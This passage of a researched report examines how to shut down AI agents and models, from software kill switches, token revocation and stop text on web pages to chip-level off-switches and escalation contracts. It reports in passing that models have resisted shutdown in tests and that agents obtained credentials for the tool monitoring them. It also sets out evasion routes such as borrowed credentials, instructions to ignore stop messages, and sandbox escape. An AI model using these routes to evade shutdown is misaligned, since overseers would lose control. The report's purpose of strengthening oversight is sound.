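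In OpenAI's example of an awkward stop, an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations when someone turns it off. OpenAI proposes that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. This works the same way as Lu's program that starts a task when an agent's signal disappears, but for a good purpose. In an emergency, an operator may be unable to tell a helpful script from a harmful one, so the deployer should approve the fallback scripts beforehand and store them where the agent cannot change them. Complicated tasks are harder because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the fallback may itself need to act like an agent.

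OpenAI also wanted the stop command to reach every agent that the first one had started, and any that those agents had started in turn. Suppose a stock-buying agent starts three helpers, and each helper starts two more. Stopping only the original agent leaves nine running. To stop all ten, the software must record which agent started which and pass the command down to each of them. This fails if one helper runs on another firm's service that does not accept the command. The 2023 paper left open how to ensure that agents start only helpers that the user can stop. One practical answer is to prevent agents from starting helpers outside the deployer's own system, though this makes the agents somewhat less useful.

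### A commercial kill switch

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a 2026 product, can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. It blocks agents at model proxies, the programs that relay their requests to a model. MuleSoft claims that a stop blocks the agent at every proxy at once and makes retries and alternative routes "completely inert". It also claims that every stop leaves a tamper-evident record and that a single Restore command returns the agent to its exact earlier state. Axios quotes the company as saying that the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". MuleSoft's announcement includes no test results for these claims.

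The product's documentation, MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a more limited stop. It works only at proxies where the customer has installed it, and only on gateways the customer manages. It identifies the agent by an exact match with a registered identifier. An agent with a direct connection to another model, or with another agent's credentials, could therefore get past it.

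Nothing stops automatically, because a person has to review the alert first. By default, the system waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem, although customers can shorten this to a minute. Missing a single alert could therefore cause a delay far longer than the stop itself takes.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back instructions that someone planted in its memory. Still, a stop that is easily reversed is valuable. MuleSoft argues that staff hesitate less when a mistake wastes only seconds, and the earlier calculation about false alarms supports this.

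### Why a revoked token may still work

An operator can also take away an agent's permissions while leaving it running. The agent usually proves its permissions with an access token, a digital pass that an identity service issues and signs. When the agent presents the token, the receiving service checks the signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), from the security firm ERNW, explains that the service does not also check with the issuer. It therefore keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

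Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default. Suppose an agent receives one at 9:50 and the operator revokes its access at 10:00. The agent cannot renew the token, but it can keep using it until 10:50, enough time for 100 actions at two a minute. The same delay affects people's accounts. Microsoft warns that Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to respond after someone deletes a user's account.

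If all 1,000 stock-buying agents have one-hour tokens issued at different times, the average token has 30 minutes left when the operator revokes them. At two actions per minute each, the agents can therefore take another 1,000 × 30 × 2 = 60,000 actions. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 60 minutes | About 60,000 |
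| Five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | About 5,000 |
| Revocation messages that take 15 minutes to arrive | 15 minutes | 30,000 |
| A check with the issuer on every request | Seconds | Few |

The pause-first time budget for the two clouds allowed five minutes for a stop to reach every agent. A company that relied on expiry alone would need tokens that last five minutes or less. But Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

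Microsoft now sends revocation messages to services that can receive them. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, these messages are meant to get a nearly immediate response but can take up to 15 minutes. Some changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day unless an administrator also revokes the user's sessions.

In these sessions, tokens can last up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that this does not weaken security, because access now ends when a message arrives instead of when the token expires. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. The caution makes sense for shutdown, because expiry is the backup if a message gets lost, and an agent taking two actions a minute could take 3,360 in 28 hours.

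The older IETF standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, lets the program that holds a token tell the issuer to cancel it, for example when a user logs out. An operator cannot rely on a misbehaving agent's software to do this, and so needs a separate control at the issuer. IETF's draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (2026) covers revocation between an identity provider and the services that depend on it, which would help when an agent works across several companies.

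Products can leave the same gap. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. A company could complete all three steps and truthfully report that it had used the kill switch while its agents were still placing orders. A performance requirement avoids this problem if the tester measures when suppliers accepted the last order. For the most dangerous permissions, such as payments, checking the token with its issuer at every use is probably worth the extra delay.

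### When stopping depends on the model

The stops described so far act on the conventional software around a model. As a separate layer, a developer can train or instruct the model itself to end its task on request. OpenAI's 2023 paper suggested making graceful shutdown a primary goal, above the system's other tasks.

A cooperative model is useful in a shutdown because it can cancel a half-finished order and report which helpers it has started. But an operator cannot check whether a model will cooperate the way she can check a setting. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, according to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell.

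### Making shutdown the AI's goal

An AI with almost any goal may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests an unusual solution, which is to give an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. If the AI is too weak to reach the off switch, its best option is to do the work. If it is capable enough to be dangerous, it can reach the switch and turn itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

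The design uses two sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The developer makes the inner sandbox weak enough that any dangerous capability would let the AI escape it. The off switch is just outside the inner sandbox, and the outer one is as strong as possible. For example, the developer could tell the AI about a website that shuts it down after a single visit. If the AI gained unrestricted web access, it could achieve its main goal at once by visiting the site and would have no need to use the access for anything else.

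Conitzer raises many of the objections himself. The AI might choose a harmful route to shutdown, or first start other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Training might also produce the wrong goal. A model with a strong habit of completing every objective could postpone its shutdown until it had finished its secondary objective. People might come to depend on an AI that takes years to find the switch. The AI might also waste effort looking for a way out, but Conitzer thinks developers could design around this.

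The most realistic objection seems to be that if a useful AI keeps turning itself off, its developers may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI until the safety valve no longer works. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking a compromised service offline, which shows how quickly a company may want to continue.

Conitzer also sketches a proof of what it would take for the method to guarantee safety. Let **c** be any dangerous set of capabilities. The proof needs four assumptions:

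- Some lower set, **a**, is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with capabilities **b**, where **a** < **b** < **c**, before they try a more powerful one.
- That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

If all four assumptions hold for every **c**, nobody ever builds an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof is simple because the assumptions are strong. A sudden jump in capability from below **a** to above **c** would violate the second, and a developer who overlooked one dangerous capability could violate the first.

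Even if the proposal worked, it would not replace an ordinary shutdown mechanism. The AI's level of capability triggers the stop, whereas an operator also needs to stop a weak agent that is repeating orders by mistake. An agent whose goal is shutdown should at least not resist the operator's command. But if it learned that operators stop agents that misbehave, it would have a reason to misbehave.

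### KillBench: stopping an agent through what it reads

The owner of a website usually has no access to the model, server or credentials of an agent that attacks it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park) tests whether text on a web page can stop such an agent anyway. Its benchmark, KillBench, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, such as harassment, collecting personal data and searching for security weaknesses. The stop text is on the second page that each agent visits.

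The benchmark has four kinds of agent: an ordinary text-based one, one that also uses images, one whose own instructions are to ignore stop messages, and one that uses a model whose safety training has been removed. It tests the first three with four models each and the last with one, for a total of 13 combinations.

The comparison covered four kinds of text. The first two were a command to stop, written by a person, and a legal warning. The third was a computer-optimised string of characters meant to make a different model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

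Some agents refuse a harmful task before they see any stop text, so the main score, the halt rate, leaves them out. If 40 of 100 agents refuse on their own and 30 of the other 60 stop as soon as they see the text, the halt rate is 50 percent. The researchers also ran 250 harmless tasks with only GPT-5.2 to test whether the text stopped legitimate agents.

| Text on the page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
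|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Rates varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard's best result was 98.1 percent, with Grok-4.3 in the agent that used images. The average rate over all four texts was 46.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 8.9 percent for Gemma4. When an agent's own instructions included an order to ignore stop messages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4 percent and the handwritten command's to 7.7 percent. This is the most damaging result, because anyone who builds a malicious agent can add such an instruction.

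These figures are also upper bounds, because every agent that had not already refused saw the text. In actual use, an agent might never open the page, or might drop the text before the model reads it. The researchers ran each combination only once and measured whether the agent stopped, but did not check whether a completed task would have caused real harm.

A deeper problem is that the method relies on the same weakness as prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads. Developers are trying to make agents ignore such instructions, and if they succeed, agents may ignore the stop text too. Newer models could therefore respond to it less reliably than the ones in the benchmark.

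Stop text may still help a website's owner in an emergency, such as when agents attacked Hugging Face and it did not know whose they were. Lee and colleagues suggest using the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings or payment forms, to limit disruption to legitimate agents.

### Should the model's cooperation count?

A model's willingness to comply should not count towards meeting a requirement for a stop, because the stop has to work when the model does not cooperate. Even at KillBench's best rate, about 19 of 1,000 agents would carry on. In a drill, the tester could replace the model with a simple program that ignores every request to stop, then check that the operator can still stop everything in time.

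A rule could instead count the model's cooperation towards reaching the safe state. The operator could give an agent the same thirty-second wind-down as in the category 1 example before cutting it off. A cooperative model would then leave fewer half-finished payments, and an uncooperative one would gain at most thirty seconds, provided that the shops' services check the agent's token on every request.

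## What can be stopped in chips and data centres?

Cutting the power stops a model server even if no software responds. This would have stopped the two copies that the engineer in Cloud A could no longer reach through the control plane. It needs no new technology, but it usually stops much more than the model, and the machines may start again when the power returns.

### Cutting power to a server, a hall or a site

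In this hypothetical example, Cloud A runs the company's model on 40 machines that draw 10 kilowatts each. They share a hall with 360 similar machines, and the site has ten such halls.

| What loses power | Load | The company's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 machines | 400 kW | 100% |
| The hall | 4,000 kW | 10% |
| The site | 40,000 kW | 1% |

Switching off the hall stops nine times as much work for other customers as for the company, and the other customers' work might include hospital records or bank payments. Switching off only the 40 machines spares those customers, but the control plane restarts the model servers elsewhere unless the engineer also sets the target number of copies to zero. If the control plane does not respond to her commands, she has to cut power to every machine that could take over the work, which may mean the whole site.

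Staff can often switch off a single server remotely, through a small management computer inside it or a power strip with a network connection. An agent that obtained the passwords for either could switch the server back on. Opening a circuit breaker by hand and locking it avoids this problem, but it takes longer, and many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so staff would have to open both breakers.

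Backup power also complicates shutdown. A large data centre usually has batteries that take over at once when the grid supply fails, and diesel generators that can then run for hours or days. If the utility disconnects the site, the model keeps running, as in the two events that Colgan and colleagues describe. To stop it, staff have to open the switches between the backup supply and the machines. A shutdown rule should therefore require that no electricity reaches the listed machines.

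### Disconnecting the network

Disconnecting the network is often a better first step than cutting the power. The machines keep running, so investigators can examine their memory, but no output leaves the hall, so agents elsewhere get no answers. Other customers' services in the hall also become unreachable, although they return faster than after a power cut. Agents inside the hall can keep working on any data and machines they can still reach. Staff need a separate management connection, or they lose remote control of the machines.

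A partial disconnection can stop training and leave inference running. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, so the chips can still answer users, but it cannot carry the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment.

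The weakness of limiting link speeds is that developers are learning to train with slower links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no study of how slow a link would have to be to prevent the largest training runs without obstructing legitimate scientific computing.

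### Confirming a shutdown from outside

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are among those it rates currently deployable.

Power readings can confirm that a whole site is off if the meter is in the right place. A utility's meter reads zero when a site switches to its generators, even if every server is still running. The outsider needs a meter between the backup supply and the machines, or some other sign of activity, such as heat. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect undeclared data centres by their heat. It should also reveal a site that is supposed to be off but is still running.

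A selective shutdown is much harder to confirm from power readings. When Cloud A switches off the company's 40 machines, the site's consumption falls by 1 percent, which ordinary changes in other customers' work could easily hide. A meter on the hall shows a fall of 10 percent, and one on the machines shows the whole load disappearing. But if the machines stay on and only the model stops, a meter cannot show what they are running instead, because power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

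Classifiers work better when they also use network traffic and chip activity, and such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from outside measurements to be difficult when a government is trying to hide something.

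Inspectors can do better because they can count the chips, see which machines are on and install cameras to check that no chips leave. But inspections are labour-intensive, so they suit scheduled or surprise drills better than emergencies.

Power cuts and inspections are possible only if someone knows which building the AI system is in. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing an escaped system through its internet address, but warns that this may be impossible if copies are running on many personal computers. As last resorts in that case, it proposes only research into shutting down parts of the power grid, electromagnetic weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyberweapons. Any of these could do more damage than the AI.

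### Embedded off-switches

A switch inside the chip would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and performs it only while it has a current authorisation.

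No "off" signal is involved, because such a signal might never reach a chip that someone has shielded or kept offline. The chip stops unless permission keeps arriving:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and the chip's owner forwards it to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
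4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation then uses up one unit.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls, and the chip's calculations fail.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates the chance of a new nonce matching one from any earlier licence at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after trillions of licences.

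To unlock one of these chips, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control, whereas an attacker can break ordinary security through a single weakness. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5 percent of an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add protection against attacks such as voltage glitches, which disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a check. That seems manageable, since blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5 percent of the chip.

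Repetition doesn't help against a flaw that all the blocks share, such as a break in the signature method. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including one that uses no cryptography. A block of that design would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain the 50 that the block requests. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year at one guess a second.

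The design's main drawback in an emergency is how long a chip could keep running. Petrie's estimate of the number of licences assumes that each block receives two a day. If each licence covers half a day of full use, a chip could run at full speed for up to 12 hours after the authoriser stopped signing licences, and for longer at a lower speed, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours.

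Ten-minute licences would meet the time limit in the earlier sample clause. But a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 144 billion signatures a day instead of 2 billion, and any network failure longer than ten minutes would stop all the chips. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that the authoriser has time to restore communication after a failure.

The design could solve part of this problem because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Staff could briefly cut the power, and the chips would not run again until the authoriser issued new licences. After an ordinary power cut, machines can be restarted as soon as power returns. Combining a power cut with licensing would stop known machines quickly and prevent the 2 a.m. restart, although chips in unknown places would still run until their allowance was gone.

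### Offline licensing

Ansari summarises a milder scheme, offline licensing, which researchers at RAND described in 2024. When a chip's licence expires, the chip keeps working, but at 1 percent of its normal performance. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they already have.

Slowing chips to 1 percent of full speed nearly stops training, since a run that would normally take 90 days would take 9,000, or almost 25 years. It is less effective against inference, because 10,000 chips at 1 percent can together do the arithmetic of 100 chips at full speed, which could keep some agents working slowly. Offline licensing would not meet a rule that allows no output after the stop time.

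### Slowing a chip through its memory

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip by degrees when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. They argue that a complete shutdown would be too drastic in such cases because it also stops other work on the chip.

The method limits the chip's memory and does not change its arithmetic circuits. Three of the four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by all of the chip's processing cores. They reduce its usable size, delay its responses or limit how often it responds. The fourth restricts access to the smaller memory inside each core. Software cannot access any of the four controls, so a model could not switch them off.

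Ma and Forzani tested the controls on a simulated A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. A language model first reads the prompt and then writes the answer, and each control mainly affects one of these phases. The table shows how much the model slowed when the chip had an eighth of the normal resource, or eight times the normal delay.

| What the control limits | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing | Time to take full effect |
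|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | About 80,000 clock cycles |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | No comparable figure |
| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles |
| Access to memory in the cores | 63% | 17% | About 5,000 cycles |

The A100 runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, so 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error. Either delay is negligible compared with the minutes people need to detect a problem and decide what to do.

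Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The memory controls slowed these far less than they slowed the language model. One simulation program was an exception, because it too relied heavily on the memory inside the cores. Switching off some of the cores instead slowed nearly every program.

These figures are for the chip, and the effect on an agent can be much smaller. Suppose a stock-buying agent acts every 30 seconds. It spends 5 of those seconds waiting for the model, which takes 1 second to read and 4 to write, and the other 25 waiting for suppliers' websites. Limiting the cache size alone increases the model's time to only 9 seconds, because the model still writes at full speed. Adding the cache delay increases it to 25 seconds, so the agent acts every 50 seconds.

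Throttling has made the model five times slower, but the 1,000 agents still take 1,200 actions a minute instead of 2,000, or fewer than 1,200 if requests have to queue. During the safety team's 30-minute review, that means 36,000 actions instead of 60,000. Throttling gives the team some time, but pausing the agents in software would work much better if the company still controls them.

### How long new chips would take

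| Method | State of development | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or the network | In use | Everything on the machines stops or loses its connection |
| Embedded off-switches | Circuit design, no working prototype | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |
| Offline licensing | Proposal, with a related commercial product | The chip falls to 1 percent of its performance |
| Throttling | Simulation | A language model loses up to 80 percent of its speed in one phase |

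Ansari places both embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing in the "requires R&D" group, meaning they are plausible but nobody has built a working prototype. The taxonomy doesn't rate Ma and Forzani's controls, but they would probably belong in the same group by its definitions.

NVIDIA's H100 chip already has some of the parts a shutdown mechanism would need. It has built-in cryptographic keys, checks that its firmware (the software stored on the chip) is genuine, and counts the operations it performs. But NVIDIA designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and they do not protect the chip against someone who can physically tamper with it.

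Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If the work began now, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, anyone who wanted to avoid the mechanisms could keep using older chips. Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so older chips become more useful over time.

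Other approaches may be quicker. Petrie also proposed a version that runs in firmware on chips' existing security hardware, though it would be easier to defeat by physical attack. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that engineers could add inside a tamper-resistant case. In November 2024, they estimated that one version could be ready to attach to existing chips in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the idea as lacking a working prototype.

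### Would the switch be a target for attackers?

The best-known objection comes from NVIDIA. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over its H20 chips. The regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the claim in a blog post a few days later (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

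NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that nobody should build kill switches into chips. It calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that NVIDIA's processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the built-in access made users distrust it.

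The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that American and allied governments use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could disable their systems too.

Petrie's design addresses some of these concerns. Its workings are public, unlike those of a secret back door. In the main version, the chips store no secret that an attacker could extract, and different batches could use different signing keys. A law could also exempt chips in scanners and cars. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so the chips would keep running when the authoriser wanted them to stop. To shut chips down, the attacker would instead have to destroy every copy of the key or block the delivery of licences.

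Licences that last for days and backup copies of the key protect against a malicious shutdown, but the long licences also make the switch slow. NVIDIA's objection is therefore right for a switch that works within minutes, since an attack on the licensing service could stop every chip that depends on it. A switch that takes days gives defenders time to respond, and it could still stop someone from getting months of use out of stolen chips.

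No mechanism will resist every attacker, and Ansari proposes a different standard for each kind. For companies and criminal groups, defeating the switch should cost more than obeying the rules. Governments have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips is implausibly expensive. A government is more likely to tamper with the chip's design or the factory. The realistic aim is to make such tampering leave evidence, which inspectors could look for by taking apart a sample of chips.

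### Who would hold the keys?

With remote disablement, whoever signs the licences can switch off other people's computers. Ansari considers this a bigger obstacle than the engineering and rates the mechanism "speculative" on political grounds. Control would lie with the few countries that produce advanced chips, mainly the United States. China's reaction to a report about the H20 suggests how chip-importing countries would respond to a real switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency, to which supporters often compare AI verification, works with the consent of its member states and cannot turn off a reactor remotely.

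The usual reply is to divide the power by requiring several governments or institutions to sign a licence. The number of signatures needed matters a great deal, as an example with five key holders shows.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal to keep chips running | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but it lets any one government stop everyone's chips. Requiring only one makes a hostile shutdown very difficult, but a single holder could keep a dangerous system running. Three of five is a reasonable compromise. Under any of these rules, the chips stop if the holders deadlock or do not answer in time. Ansari found no prototype of shared control and lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems.

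### Why a chip switch cannot single out a model

In Petrie's design, a licence lets a chip run any program. If the authoriser refuses licences for the chips in Cloud A's hall, the hospital's software stops along with the stock-buying model. Ma and Forzani's controls can slow language models more than other programs, but they cannot single out one language model.

The authoriser could limit its refusal of licences to the chips running the dangerous model. It would need the cloud operator's records to find them, and the control plane may move the model while someone is reading those records. An operator who can supply accurate records can probably stop the model in software anyway.

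A better answer would be for the chip to produce signed proof of what it is running. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area that can do something like this, but Ansari reports that it does not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, such as training the largest models. *Technical Requirements* also lists the possibility of creating models that run only on particular hardware. A chip switch could then work on the customer's copy in the two-cloud example, because the weights would be useless on unlicensed machines. The paper gives this idea its lowest readiness rating.

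For these reasons, a chip switch suits cases where officials want to stop all advanced computing in a particular place, or all use of stolen chips, but it is a poor tool for stopping one model in a shared data centre.

### What Congress is about to require

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling rather than shutdown. It would require makers of advanced AI chips to help verify that exported chips have not reached prohibited destinations such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, without making remote disablement compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

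*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June, is more explicit. Nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Companies could comply with on-site audits or with software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

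The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's defence bill also included the Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose agreement was necessary approved adding the Act to the final defence package. Eastland's sources say the Act was changed only minimally. Congress has not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

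NVIDIA now requires neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software reports where a chip is but cannot disable it.

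Location data would still help in a shutdown, because officials would know which building the chips were in and could ask staff there to cut the power. But the requirements in Huizenga's version do not apply to chips inside the United States. If Clouds A and B are both in the country, the Act would not help anyone find the machines that run the company's model.

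## Where should the shutdown point sit, and who should operate it?

Even if officials know where the machines are, someone has to be responsible for stopping them. Each layer of the deployment stack offers a possible shutdown point, and four tests help to compare them:

- Reach: how many running copies of the model does it stop?
- Selectivity: how much else stops with them?
- Speed: how soon does the stop take effect?
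- Independence: could the AI system, or someone who has taken over the developer's accounts, block it?

The table applies these tests to the two-cloud example, in which the company runs 1,000 agents and one customer has its own copy of the model.

| Shutdown point | Reach | What else stops | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' keys | The 1,000 agents | Nothing | Seconds to an hour, depending on the tokens | Low if agents can reach the system that issues keys |
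| Developer's model servers | Both clouds | The model's other users | Minutes | Low if agents have the developer's passwords |
| Cloud operator's control plane | One cloud | Nothing, or everything in the company's account | Minutes | Higher, because another company holds the controls |
| Power to a hall | One hall | 360 other machines | Minutes to hours | High |
| Chip licences | Every licensed chip, even in unknown places | All work on those chips | Hours to days | High |

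Shutdowns at lower layers are harder to evade because they depend less on software that an agent could have altered, but they also cause more collateral damage. Cutting power to the hall affects other people's work, while ending only the company's jobs in Cloud A does not.

Shutdown points also differ in reach. An engineer at the company can stop the model in both clouds with one decision, while a power cut affects only one building. An official who relies on power cuts has to know every building the model might be in and cut power to all of them at about the same time.

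### Developer, cloud operator or chip?

The developer is best placed to act first, because it knows which jobs run the model and which customers use it. Bhargava told TechTarget that the main burden of the AI Kill Switch Act would fall on frontier developers, because businesses that merely use a model cannot build a stop function into it. How selectively the developer can shut a model down depends on preparation. After the June order against Anthropic, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

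A shutdown mechanism that relies on the developer fails when the developer misjudges the danger or loses control of its own systems. OpenAI's staff let the July test continue after a warning, and agents later obtained credentials for the tool monitoring them. An agent with the developer's administrator passwords could restart the model as fast as an engineer stopped it.

A cloud operator has its own staff and passwords, and it can already end a customer's jobs. If the customer has labelled the jobs, the operator can end only the ones it needs to; otherwise it may have to suspend the whole account. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew that businesses give each agent workload its own identity in the cloud, then use the cloud's existing controls to revoke that workload's access.

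In the two-cloud example, both operators have to act, because otherwise the agents' requests move to the other cloud. The arrangement also assumes that the developer and the cloud operator are different companies. Google develops models and runs a cloud, so for its own models, the cloud operator's role would have to go to an outside firm or a separate unit with separate passwords.

Only chip switches can reach machines that nobody can find, but the necessary chips would not be widespread before 2032, and the switches could not stop one model without stopping everything else on the same chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates data-centre restrictions as highly ready and restrictions built into hardware as having low readiness. It also gives software restrictions a low rating, and notes separately that they may be easier to subvert than other methods. Both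 judgments are about governments restricting other people's computing, so they are weak evidence of whether a developer can stop its own service.

The remaining option is to use several layers in a fixed order, so that the shutdown can continue if one layer fails. However, each company may wait for another to act. A developer may hope that the problem is minor, while the cloud operator assumes that the developer has it under control. Time limits reduce this danger, because each operator knows when to act. Extra shutdown points also give attackers more targets and create more chances of a shutdown being triggered in error. Even so, an order of escalation is the best of these options, because a single shutdown point is useless once an agent or a thief gets around it.

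### First, second and last resort

In the two-cloud example, the order could be as follows. The time limits are invented.

| Order | Shutdown point | Operator | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Model servers in both clouds and the agents' keys | The company | As soon as a trigger condition is met |
| Second | The company's model and agent jobs | Cloud A's and Cloud B's operators, together | At the company's request, or if it has not confirmed a stop within ten minutes |
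| Last resort | Network connections, then power | The owners of the data centres, on a state order | If the jobs are still running after another ten minutes and the danger justifies stopping other customers |

When the company's monitoring software detects a trigger condition, it alerts the company's staff and both cloud operators, which starts the ten-minute clock. A state authority should also be able to start the clock, because an agent that controls the monitoring software could suppress the alert. The cloud operators need to know only that the company has not confirmed a stop, not what has gone wrong.

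Suppose the company's own stop fails completely and the agents keep taking 2,000 actions a minute. If the cloud operators stop them at minute 20, the agents will have taken 40,000 actions. With the same technology but no arrangements made in advance, suppose the operators need three hours to verify who is calling and ask their lawyers whether they may act. The agents will have taken 380,000 actions by minute 190.

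The state orders the last-resort stop but should not normally carry it out, because officials do not know which breaker feeds which machine. A British proposal, Alex Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let a minister, or someone the minister designated, close the premises and turn off the systems if an operator appeared to be breaking the rules on emergency shutdown. This power is useful against an operator that refuses to act, provided that the government has people trained to use it safely.

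### Contracts and contact routes

Most of the time saved in the example comes from contracts. A cloud operator that ends a major customer's jobs by mistake risks a lawsuit, so the contract has to protect it. It could include the following terms:

> Within ten minutes of a verified request, or of the developer's failure to confirm a stop, the cloud operator must end all jobs on the developer's list and prevent replacements from starting at any of its sites. It must preserve the logs and stored files. It owes no damages for acting in good faith, even if the alarm was false. The developer, the cloud operators, the data-centre owners and the state authority must each have someone with the power to act on duty at all hours. They must have two ways to reach each other, at least one of which must not depend on a service they may have to stop. Anyone who receives a request must verify it through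 a contact agreed in advance.

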